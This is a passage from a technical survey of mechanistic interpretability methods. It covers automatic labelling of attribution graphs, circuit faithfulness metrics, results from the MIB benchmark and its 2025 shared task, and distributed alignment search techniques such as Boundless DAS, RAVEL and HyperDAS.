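A later comparison suggests that learned features still have an advantage here. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the units in 100 graphs of this kind into meaningful groups, once with transcoder features and once with neurons, both from Gemma 2 2B. The language model grouped 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. However, Patel and colleagues kept about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 features, so that the number of grouped units would be similar (32 neurons and 27 features). Some of the ungrouped neurons may simply have been less important.

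Neurons now look like the sensible place to start when looking for a small set of parts to ablate or steer, since they are exact and require no extra training. The evidence still tends to favor learned features for understanding what a circuit does, though it comes from few tasks and small models.

### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and transcoders learn from a model's activations. Another approach is to split up its weights. Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues followed later that year with a more stable version, stochastic parameter decomposition. Both methods train a set of simpler pieces to add up to the original weights, while requiring that the model need only a few of them on any one input. Each piece of the weights is then a candidate mechanism.

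The main experiments in those two papers used small artificial networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, so they are evidence that the idea can work but don't show that it works on language models. In 2025, Gao and colleagues avoided the decomposition problem by training transformers with sparse weights from the start, but that approach explains only the models trained this way.

### Labelling the graph automatically

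Neurons and learned features have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a single attribution graph fully, which rules out annotating thousands of prompts by hand. Two systems published in 2026 use language models for this step.

People usually label a neuron by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes at that position. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often had their largest effect on predictions several tokens later. ADAG therefore describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the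 neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer.

The system then works as follows:

1. **Trace.** Build a graph of neurons for every prompt in a dataset, using RelP.
2. **Compare.** For each pair of neurons, measure how similar their input profiles are and how similar their output profiles are. Set negative similarities to zero, take the harmonic mean of the two, and average it over the prompts where both neurons appear.
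3. **Cluster.** Group the neurons by these scores into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses.
4. **Describe.** Have one model write several descriptions of each cluster, and have a second model use each description to predict the cluster's profile. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

The harmonic mean keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, their score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45. If their output similarity is negative, the score is 0. With 16 clusters on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the clusters were not sharply separated. They scored 0.07 on a scale from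 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully distinct), and using 64 clusters raised the score to 0.19.

To test the descriptions, Arora and colleagues took eight groups of neurons that people had already put together for the Dallas question, and had both an expert and the system describe them. The average correlations were:

| What the description predicts | Human | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
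| Which answers the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the system, because it kept the best of 20 descriptions according to the same score that the table reports.

On the capitals dataset, the full ADAG pipeline found some clusters whose effects match their labels. Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating the "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer. Most clusters had little effect when ablated alone, and some descriptions are muddled. For example, the input description of the "Iowa geography" cluster links the word "Rapids" to New York City.

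Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful medical advice. They grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, then switched each cluster off or doubled its activations. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off a cluster labelled as a safety redirect raised this to 88%, as expected, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. A cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" had the opposite effect from what its name suggests. Switching it off eliminated the harmful answers, and doubling its activations raised their share to 38%.

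Patel and colleagues use a simpler pipeline that doesn't compute attribution profiles. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each transcoder feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and revises the grouping. A small graph costs about 5 cents, and one with nearly 600 features costs about 60 cents.

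They compared the groups with human annotations of 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B, using two tests. In the first, a model is given a description of a group and must pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the second, it must pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Picks the right feature | Picks the right texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
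| Human | 67% | 82% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 81% | 82% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93% | 83% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22% | 55% | |

The first test is partly circular because the pipeline forms its groups by comparing descriptions of features, and the test measures whether a model can match the same kind of description to a group. The second test uses real texts, and on it the pipeline's groups and the human groups score about the same. Patel and colleagues had a model write the descriptions of the human groups, so neither test evaluates the names that people gave those groups.

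For 97 of 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing some place, the pipeline produced a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. Two of the other three graphs contained a suitable feature that the pipeline missed, and the third contained none. Doubling the activations of these groups raised the probability of the right answer, and switching them off lowered it. But the instructions to GPT-5 mini mention neighbouring states and nearby countries, so they may suit this task better than most other tasks.

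Addition was much harder. Earlier research had found that a model adds numbers through parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. On about 200 addition prompts, the pipeline mostly produced groups such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Only 12 of 1,885 groups had labels describing anything like an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. A high score therefore means that the features in a group have something in common, but that is not necessarily what makes them useful to the model. The pipeline missed the mechanism partly because it ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, all of which a person would use.

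When labels take little work to produce, researchers can also use them to search for behaviours worth studying. In 2024, Marks and colleagues had already grouped a model's predictions into thousands of behaviours automatically and found a feature circuit for each. Patel and colleagues labelled the graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how surprising each one was, and examined the ten most promising by hand. They judged two interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's continuation later named a river. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they treat such graphs as a source of hypotheses, and testing this one would still require an intervention.

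## Measuring circuits and comparing the search methods

One way to judge a search method is to check whether it finds the circuit that people traced by hand. But few tasks have such a circuit, and it may be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues' was. Most comparisons therefore measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

### The faithfulness ratio

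The usual measure is the faithfulness ratio introduced earlier, which Mueller and colleagues use. It takes how far the circuit's logit difference rises above that of the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated, and divides this by the same figure for the full model. Take the Mary and John prompt, with a counterfactual that exchanges the two names, and suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.0. In the empty circuit every part has its counterfactual value, so the logit difference is −3.0 and the denominator is 6.0. With invented values for three circuits:

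| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | (−0.6 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.4 |
| B | 1.8 | (1.8 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.8 |
| C | 4.8 | (4.8 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 1.3 |

Circuit C gives "Mary" a larger logit lead over "John" than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that reduce this lead, such as the negative name movers. With these prompts, a circuit gives the right name the higher logit only if it scores above 0.5, so circuit A, at 0.4, still ranks "John" first.

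### One score for many circuit sizes

A method can find the best circuit with 1% of the edges and a poor one with 10%, so a comparison at a single size depends on which size the researcher picked. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten sizes, which are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They join the points with straight lines and calculate the two areas described earlier, one for each aim:

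- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for finding parts that help, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for matching the full model, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and overshooting the full model counts against a circuit as much as falling short.

Both areas give every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so half of the weight falls on circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 for this reason alone. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the model, then climbs to 1, averaging about 0.5 over the second half, so the area is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the same arithmetic, its CMD is about 0.75.

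In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed the circuit recognition score (CRS) in *Slaying the Hydra* to give small circuits more weight:

CRS = sum of w × min(1, faithfulness) over all sizes / sum of w

The weight w of each size is its spacing from its neighbours on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. For the ten sizes above, the shares of the total weight work out as follows:

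| Circuit sizes | Share of CPR and CMD | Share of CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 2% to 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 50% and 100% | 65% | 20% |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject–verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B where the choice of score reverses which of two rankings of the attention heads is better. Circuits built from one ranking recover the behaviour from the smallest size onward. Circuits built from the other recover nothing until they include about 1% of the heads, and then overshoot the full model.

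| Ranking | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | CRS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Recovers late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The late ranking also scores slightly better on CMD, even though CMD penalises overshoot, because CMD gives little weight to the sizes where that ranking fails. The early ranking is more useful for finding a small circuit. But CRS caps faithfulness at 1, so it cannot distinguish a circuit that matches the model's preference from one that triples it. CRS therefore works best alongside CMD.

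A month earlier, Arora and colleagues had proposed a similar score called compactness. It also uses a logarithmic scale, but at each circuit size it measures the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual's answer. Overshoot therefore doesn't affect the score, but the score also doesn't reflect how strongly the circuit prefers the right answer.

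### The benchmark's circuit track

The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), fixes the prompts, the counterfactuals and the scoring so that results from different groups are comparable. It covers four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. There are four kinds of task:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
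- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt contains the answer
- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy and a hard part

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the other two because methods tuned on the same few tasks may not work on others. Not every model can do every task, so there are 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

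Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload their circuits or scores to a leaderboard, which tests them on hidden prompts. The hidden IOI prompts use names and objects that are not in the public data. Some test sets are small. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists 1,000 hidden prompts for IOI but only 50 for the colour questions.

The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues' baseline tests. All the methods use counterfactual values except information flow routes, which involves no patching. A dash means the method required too much compute to run.

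| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colours | Llama, IOI | Llama, ARC easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
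| Learned mask (Uniform Gradient Sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of components, with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average, but not by much. Its mean CMD over all results, with addition and subtraction combined, is 0.07, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG on activations. The activation version would come first without Llama's two ARC results.

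Small differences in scores on the colour questions mean little, because EAP scored 0.18 on them for Llama in these results but 0.09 in the table that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* published later.

Circuits made of whole components did poorly, mostly because the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing edges. A head in GPT-2 small's first layer has 409 of them, or 1.3% of the model's 32,491 edges, so it doesn't fit into any circuit limited to 1% of the edges or less.

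### Why exact patching can lose

Attribution patching approximates the exact effect of patching each edge. Using the exact effects worked at least as well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but not on the same task in Qwen, where the CMD was 0.49.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, which makes its scores noisier. It also measures each edge alone, and the effect of removing many edges together can be quite different. But EAP also measures each edge alone and still scored 0.16 on Qwen, so the second reason cannot explain the whole gap. The learned mask, which considers many edges at once, did not score highest either.

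Exact patching evidently found edges that help Qwen with the IOI task, even though its circuits matched the full model poorly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a CPR of 1.21 for exact patching on this task and 0.26 for EAP, which is about the same as a random ordering.

### Tests with a known answer

Faithfulness can't show whether a search found the right edges, because nobody knows which edges are right in a model trained on ordinary text. Artificial models with known circuits avoid this problem. Some are compiled programs, like the Tracr models described earlier. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) instead uses transformers trained to implement known circuits.

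Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do IOI using a circuit they had specified. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal constants | 0.77 |
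| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than guessing, meaning it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others. So an edge's own effect is an unreliable guide to whether it belongs to the circuit, even when measured by real patching. I would not read much into the exact figure, because it comes from one model and one task. The results are also noisy, since the random rankings averaged 0.44 over three attempts when they should average 0.5.

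Of the three EAP variants, the one that uses counterfactual values ranked last here, which supports the earlier point that its advantage on CMD comes largely from matching the test.

These tests cover only the search. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test the next step, where a language model explains what a circuit's components do.

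### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a public competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues combined integer programming with more careful use of the signs of EAP-IG scores. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods in three ways. The parallel version averages the scores from EAP and both kinds of EAP-IG. The sequential version starts training an Edge Pruning mask from EAP-IG scores, which makes it converge faster. The hybrid version averages the scores from all four methods.

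The table gives results on the hidden test set, as CMD / CPR, for the three combinations that most entries covered.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Integer programming with sign rules | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
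| Whole paths | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

On IOI the baseline's CMD was already close to 0, so there was little room for improvement. The hybrid improved CPR more, but Mondorf and colleagues' claim to the best overall performance is based on only these three combinations, because they submitted nothing for Gemma or Llama. Nikankin and colleagues covered more combinations. Their one bad result was on Llama's colour questions, where their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. The organisers concluded that there was no clear winner and the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times.

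### Results since then

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which needs one backward pass, on Llama 3.1 8B as part of their work on neuron circuits. RelP had the best CMD on three of the benchmark's five tasks for that model and the second best on the other two. They took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues' paper, so the comparison does not include the shared task's entries.

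In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the official leaderboard by CPR, which rewards overshoot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescored its released circuits on the public test data and found that most of its CPR lead over their own method, JuntaLearner, came from overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, worse than that of the random circuits in Mueller and colleagues' tests.

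This comparison comes from a rival group and covers circuits of whole components, not the edge circuits that lead the leaderboard. Even in this comparison, Matryoshka Attribution had a better CRS than JuntaLearner because its faithfulness rose earlier. In Arora and colleagues' own tests, it beat integrated gradients on compactness for some types of component and was close behind for others. The method therefore seems to find a small set of parts that can do the task, but those parts do it far more strongly than the model does.

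Arora and colleagues also found that Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads mostly alike but ranked MLP blocks differently. This fits the earlier finding that plain attribution patching is especially inaccurate for MLP outputs, and it means the choice of method matters more when a search includes MLP blocks.

Miller and colleagues showed that changing the kind of ablation can also reverse the ranking of methods. Seth and colleagues give this as the reason their software library, CircuitKIT, runs six checks on a circuit instead of reporting a single faithfulness score.

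### Choosing a method

EAP-IG on inputs is a sensible default for a first search over edges. It works on all four models in the benchmark, and Seth and colleagues recommend it too. RelP is worth trying on models of around 8 billion parameters, where each pass takes a lot of compute, or when the search includes MLP blocks or neurons. It has been tested less, and its scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend.

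In a model as small as GPT-2 small, exact patching of whole attention heads takes little time and avoids approximation errors. Exact patching of edges is harder to justify, given how slow it is and its results on Qwen. ACDC is just as slow, so it makes more sense as the second stage that Syed and colleagues recommend.

The purpose matters as much as the size of the model:

| Purpose | Method to try | Main caution |
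|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the full model's behaviour | EAP-IG, ranked by absolute score | Judge it by CMD, not CPR |
| Find a small set of parts that can do the task | Matryoshka Attribution | Check how far it overshoots |
| Find heads whose removal stops the behaviour | Exact patching of heads in small models, JuntaLearner in larger ones | Check the damage to other tasks |
| Search without counterfactual prompts | IBCircuit or contextual decomposition (CD-T) | The reference prompts still affect the result |

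Learned masks with a fixed sparsity penalty are a poor choice for comparing many circuit sizes, because training all the masks took Arora and colleagues about 50 times as much compute as one run of Matryoshka Attribution. The benchmark has no scores for models much larger than 8 billion parameters, so for those models these recommendations are based on how compute grows with model size.

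## Finding the subspace that carries a named variable

Finding a model's circuit for addition does not show whether the model represents a carry, or where. To find out, researchers guess the algorithm and write it as a small program with named variables. They then check whether changing a variable in the program has the same effect on the output as changing some part of the model. If the effects always match, the program is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but responds to changes in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers propose the algorithm before they search for matching subspaces.

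### Importing a carry

Mueller and colleagues use a program like this for adding two-digit numbers:

- carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
- last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits
- leading digits of the answer = sum of the tens digits + carry

An interchange intervention runs the program on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it takes on another input, the source, which is a counterfactual prompt. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Setting the base's carry to 0 lowers the leading digit of the answer by 1 and leaves the last digit unchanged, so the program outputs 32 instead of 42.

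The same experiment on the model is activation patching with only part of an activation, copied from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. The output gives a clue to what the copied part carried:

| Model's output | What the copied part probably carried |
|---|---|
| 42 | nothing that affects the answer |
| 32 | the carry alone |
| 77 | the whole sum |

Neither prompt's own answer is 32, so the model is unlikely to output 32 by accident. One match is still weak evidence, so researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the model gives the output the program predicts.

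### Exchanging one direction

The simplest places to look for a variable are the single dimensions of a vector, but a variable can be present without lining up with any of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden units compute:

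h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and well below 1.8 otherwise, so the network is always right.

If the base has p = 0 and q = 1, and we import p from a source where both are 1, the program predicts "true". Copying h₁ from the source changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". This fails because the network represents p along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both units. Replacing the base vector's component along this direction with the source's gives "true", as predicted.

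As an example of the exchange, suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and the direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

1. Measure the base along the direction: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
2. Measure the source along it: 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6.
3. Add the difference, 2.0, times the direction to the base: (3, 1) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6).

The new vector measures 4.6 along the direction, like the source. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), it measures −1.8, exactly as the base did. For a subspace with several directions at right angles to each other, one makes them the rows of a matrix R:

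new activation = base + Rᵀ(R × source − R × base)

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds these directions by gradient descent:

1. **Make the pairs.** Write the program, choose a variable, and run the interchange intervention in the program for many pairs of inputs. This gives a predicted output for each pair, such as 32.
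2. **Choose a site.** Pick a layer, a token position and the number of directions.
3. **Learn the directions.** Start with random directions at right angles to each other. Exchange the part of the activation that lies along them, and adjust them so that the model gives the predicted output a higher probability. The model's weights stay frozen.
4. **Test.** Measure the IIA on new pairs.

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their program had one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for these variables on the training pairs. A search over groups of single dimensions reached 60%, where chance is about 50%.

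A perfect IIA doesn't prove that a subspace stores the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search inside this subspace isolated the identity of one of the words with an IIA of about 97%. The subspace therefore seems to store the two words, and the model could compute their relation later. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, which is good evidence that this network had already computed whether the objects matched.

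Exchanges can also mislead because they can create activations unlike those the model produces by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that DAS and other common methods often do this.

### Choosing the size and the place

If the subspace has too few directions, the exchange may move only part of the variable, and if it has too many, the exchange may also move other information. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes one solution, which is to train separately at several sizes and keep the best. But a vector in a 7-billion-parameter model can have 4,096 dimensions, too many to try every size.

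Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the directions. It rotates the whole vector into new coordinates and gives each coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's value). If the variable occupies the coordinates up to a boundary b, the weight of coordinate i is roughly:

weight = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

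With b = 2.5 and β = 1, the first four weights are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. They change smoothly with b, so gradient descent can move the boundary. Training also gradually lowers β. At β = 0.1 the weights are about 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, which amounts to exchanging the first two coordinates and leaving the rest unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote four programs that all solve the task perfectly, so we cannot tell from right answers alone which one the model resembles. The table compares each program's best IIA with the approximate score of random directions.

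| Variables in the program | Best IIA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both bounds, stored together as one range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above the 0.60 that random directions get. The first two programs fit much better. They are also compatible, because the first does not specify how the model checks the upper bound.

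The results generalized to new settings. Directions that Wu and colleagues learned with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked equally well for 2.51 to 5.51. For the two-bound program, adding irrelevant text or asking for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no lowered the IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

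Boundless DAS still requires a search over layers and token positions. Wu and colleagues trained it at seven layers and at every token position from the price to the end of the prompt. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, trained it at every second layer of several newer models to compare three explanations of how a model picks a pronoun. They then froze the subspace learned for each explanation and tested it on data designed for the other two. Two of the subspaces tended to succeed and fail together, so the models may not have separate variables for those two explanations. This check is useful whenever two programs both score well.

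### Selecting from ready-made features

DAS constructs new directions for each variable. An alternative is to start with an existing set of features and learn which of them to exchange, using the same kind of mask as in circuit searches. Here the training target is the output that the program predicts. Researchers have applied such masks to three sets of features:

- **Standard dimensions.** These are the coordinates of the activation vector as it stands.
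- **Principal components.** These are directions at right angles to each other, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible.
- **Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features.** These are the same learned features that appear in sparse feature circuits.

A mask can only select from the units or features it starts with, so in the two-unit network above, no mask over h₁ and h₂ could exchange p and leave q unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that SAE features have another disadvantage. An SAE reconstructs vectors imperfectly, so converting a vector into features and back changes it even if no feature is exchanged, whereas a rotation can be reversed exactly.

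### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An exchange that changes the intended variable may also change others. Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) to measure this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone.

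Suppose a search has returned a subspace for "continent". The test copies that subspace from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" into two prompts about Paris:

| Base prompt | Output before | Output after, if the subspace carries only the continent |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French |

The Cause score is the percentage of exchanges that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is the percentage that leave other attributes unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues use prompts that the model answers correctly, so a method that changed nothing would get a Cause score of 0, an Iso score of about 100, and a Disentangle score of about 50.

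Plain DAS trains only for the first goal. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS, which adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = error on the target attribute + average error on the other attributes

The table gives their overall scores for Llama 2 7B, at the best layer, on entities or prompt wordings that did not appear in training.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
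|---|---|---|
| Exchange the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask over standard dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask over standard dimensions | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Several of these methods did no better than changing nothing. Huang and colleagues chose the principal components and SAE features with a linear classifier, which can pick features that contain the information but that the model doesn't use. This selection may partly explain the poor scores for those two methods.

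Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, which is consistent with their carrying other attributes as well. Multi-task DAS did well with only about 4% of the dimensions. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating the same pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, which suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

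### HyperDAS

Huang and colleagues made every exchange at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS chooses the tokens automatically. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's activations on both prompts. This network matches tokens in the source with tokens in the base, and also outputs a vector v that adapts a shared set of directions to the attribute. It does this by a reflection:

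H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

A reflection preserves angles, so the new directions are still at right angles to each other. The researcher still has to choose the layer.

This flexibility meant the second network could earn a high score without finding a subspace for any attribute. It could work out which attribute the base prompt asked about and make an exchange only when that was the target attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the relevant part of the base prompt.

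On RAVEL with Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate copy trained for each entity type and 80.7 with one copy trained on all five. Multi-task DAS scored 76.0. In one comparison, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much compute as training Multi-task DAS.

However, much of the gain seems to depend on treating the two prompts differently. For cities with three-token names, HyperDAS usually took the attribute from the last token of the city name in the source prompt and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the city name in the base prompt. If a subspace stores an attribute, the same position should work in both prompts. A version that Sun and colleagues trained to treat the prompts alike scored 76.9 with separate copies, barely above multi-task DAS, and 54.8 with a single copy.

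### The benchmark's variable track

RAVEL tests one kind of knowledge. The variable track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark combines part of RAVEL with addition problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions and IOI. For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched every layer and a few hand-picked token positions. They trained the masks, including those over SAE features, on the same predicted outputs as DAS, so this comparison avoids the problem with RAVEL's classifier.

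The table gives IIA in percent for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer's position and letter come from the questions about an object's colour.

| Variable and model | DAS | Mask: standard dimensions | Mask: principal components | Mask: SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's position, Gemma | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
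| Answer's position, Llama | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 65 (76) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Answer's letter, Gemma | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 63 (79) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
| Answer's letter, Llama | 90 (99) | 85 (98) | 49 (60) | 74 (99) | 74 (100) |
| City's continent, Gemma | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| City's continent, Llama | 69 (77) | 64 (69) | 65 (78) | 64 (73) | 52 (61) |
| Carry, Gemma | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
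| Carry, Llama | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS had the highest average in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and variable that the benchmark scores by IIA. The exceptions were both for the carry, where it tied with a mask on Llama and came slightly behind on Gemma. Its advantage is smaller at the best layer, where a mask sometimes equals or beats it. Its lead is unsurprising because DAS is the only one of these methods that can construct new directions to fit the variable.

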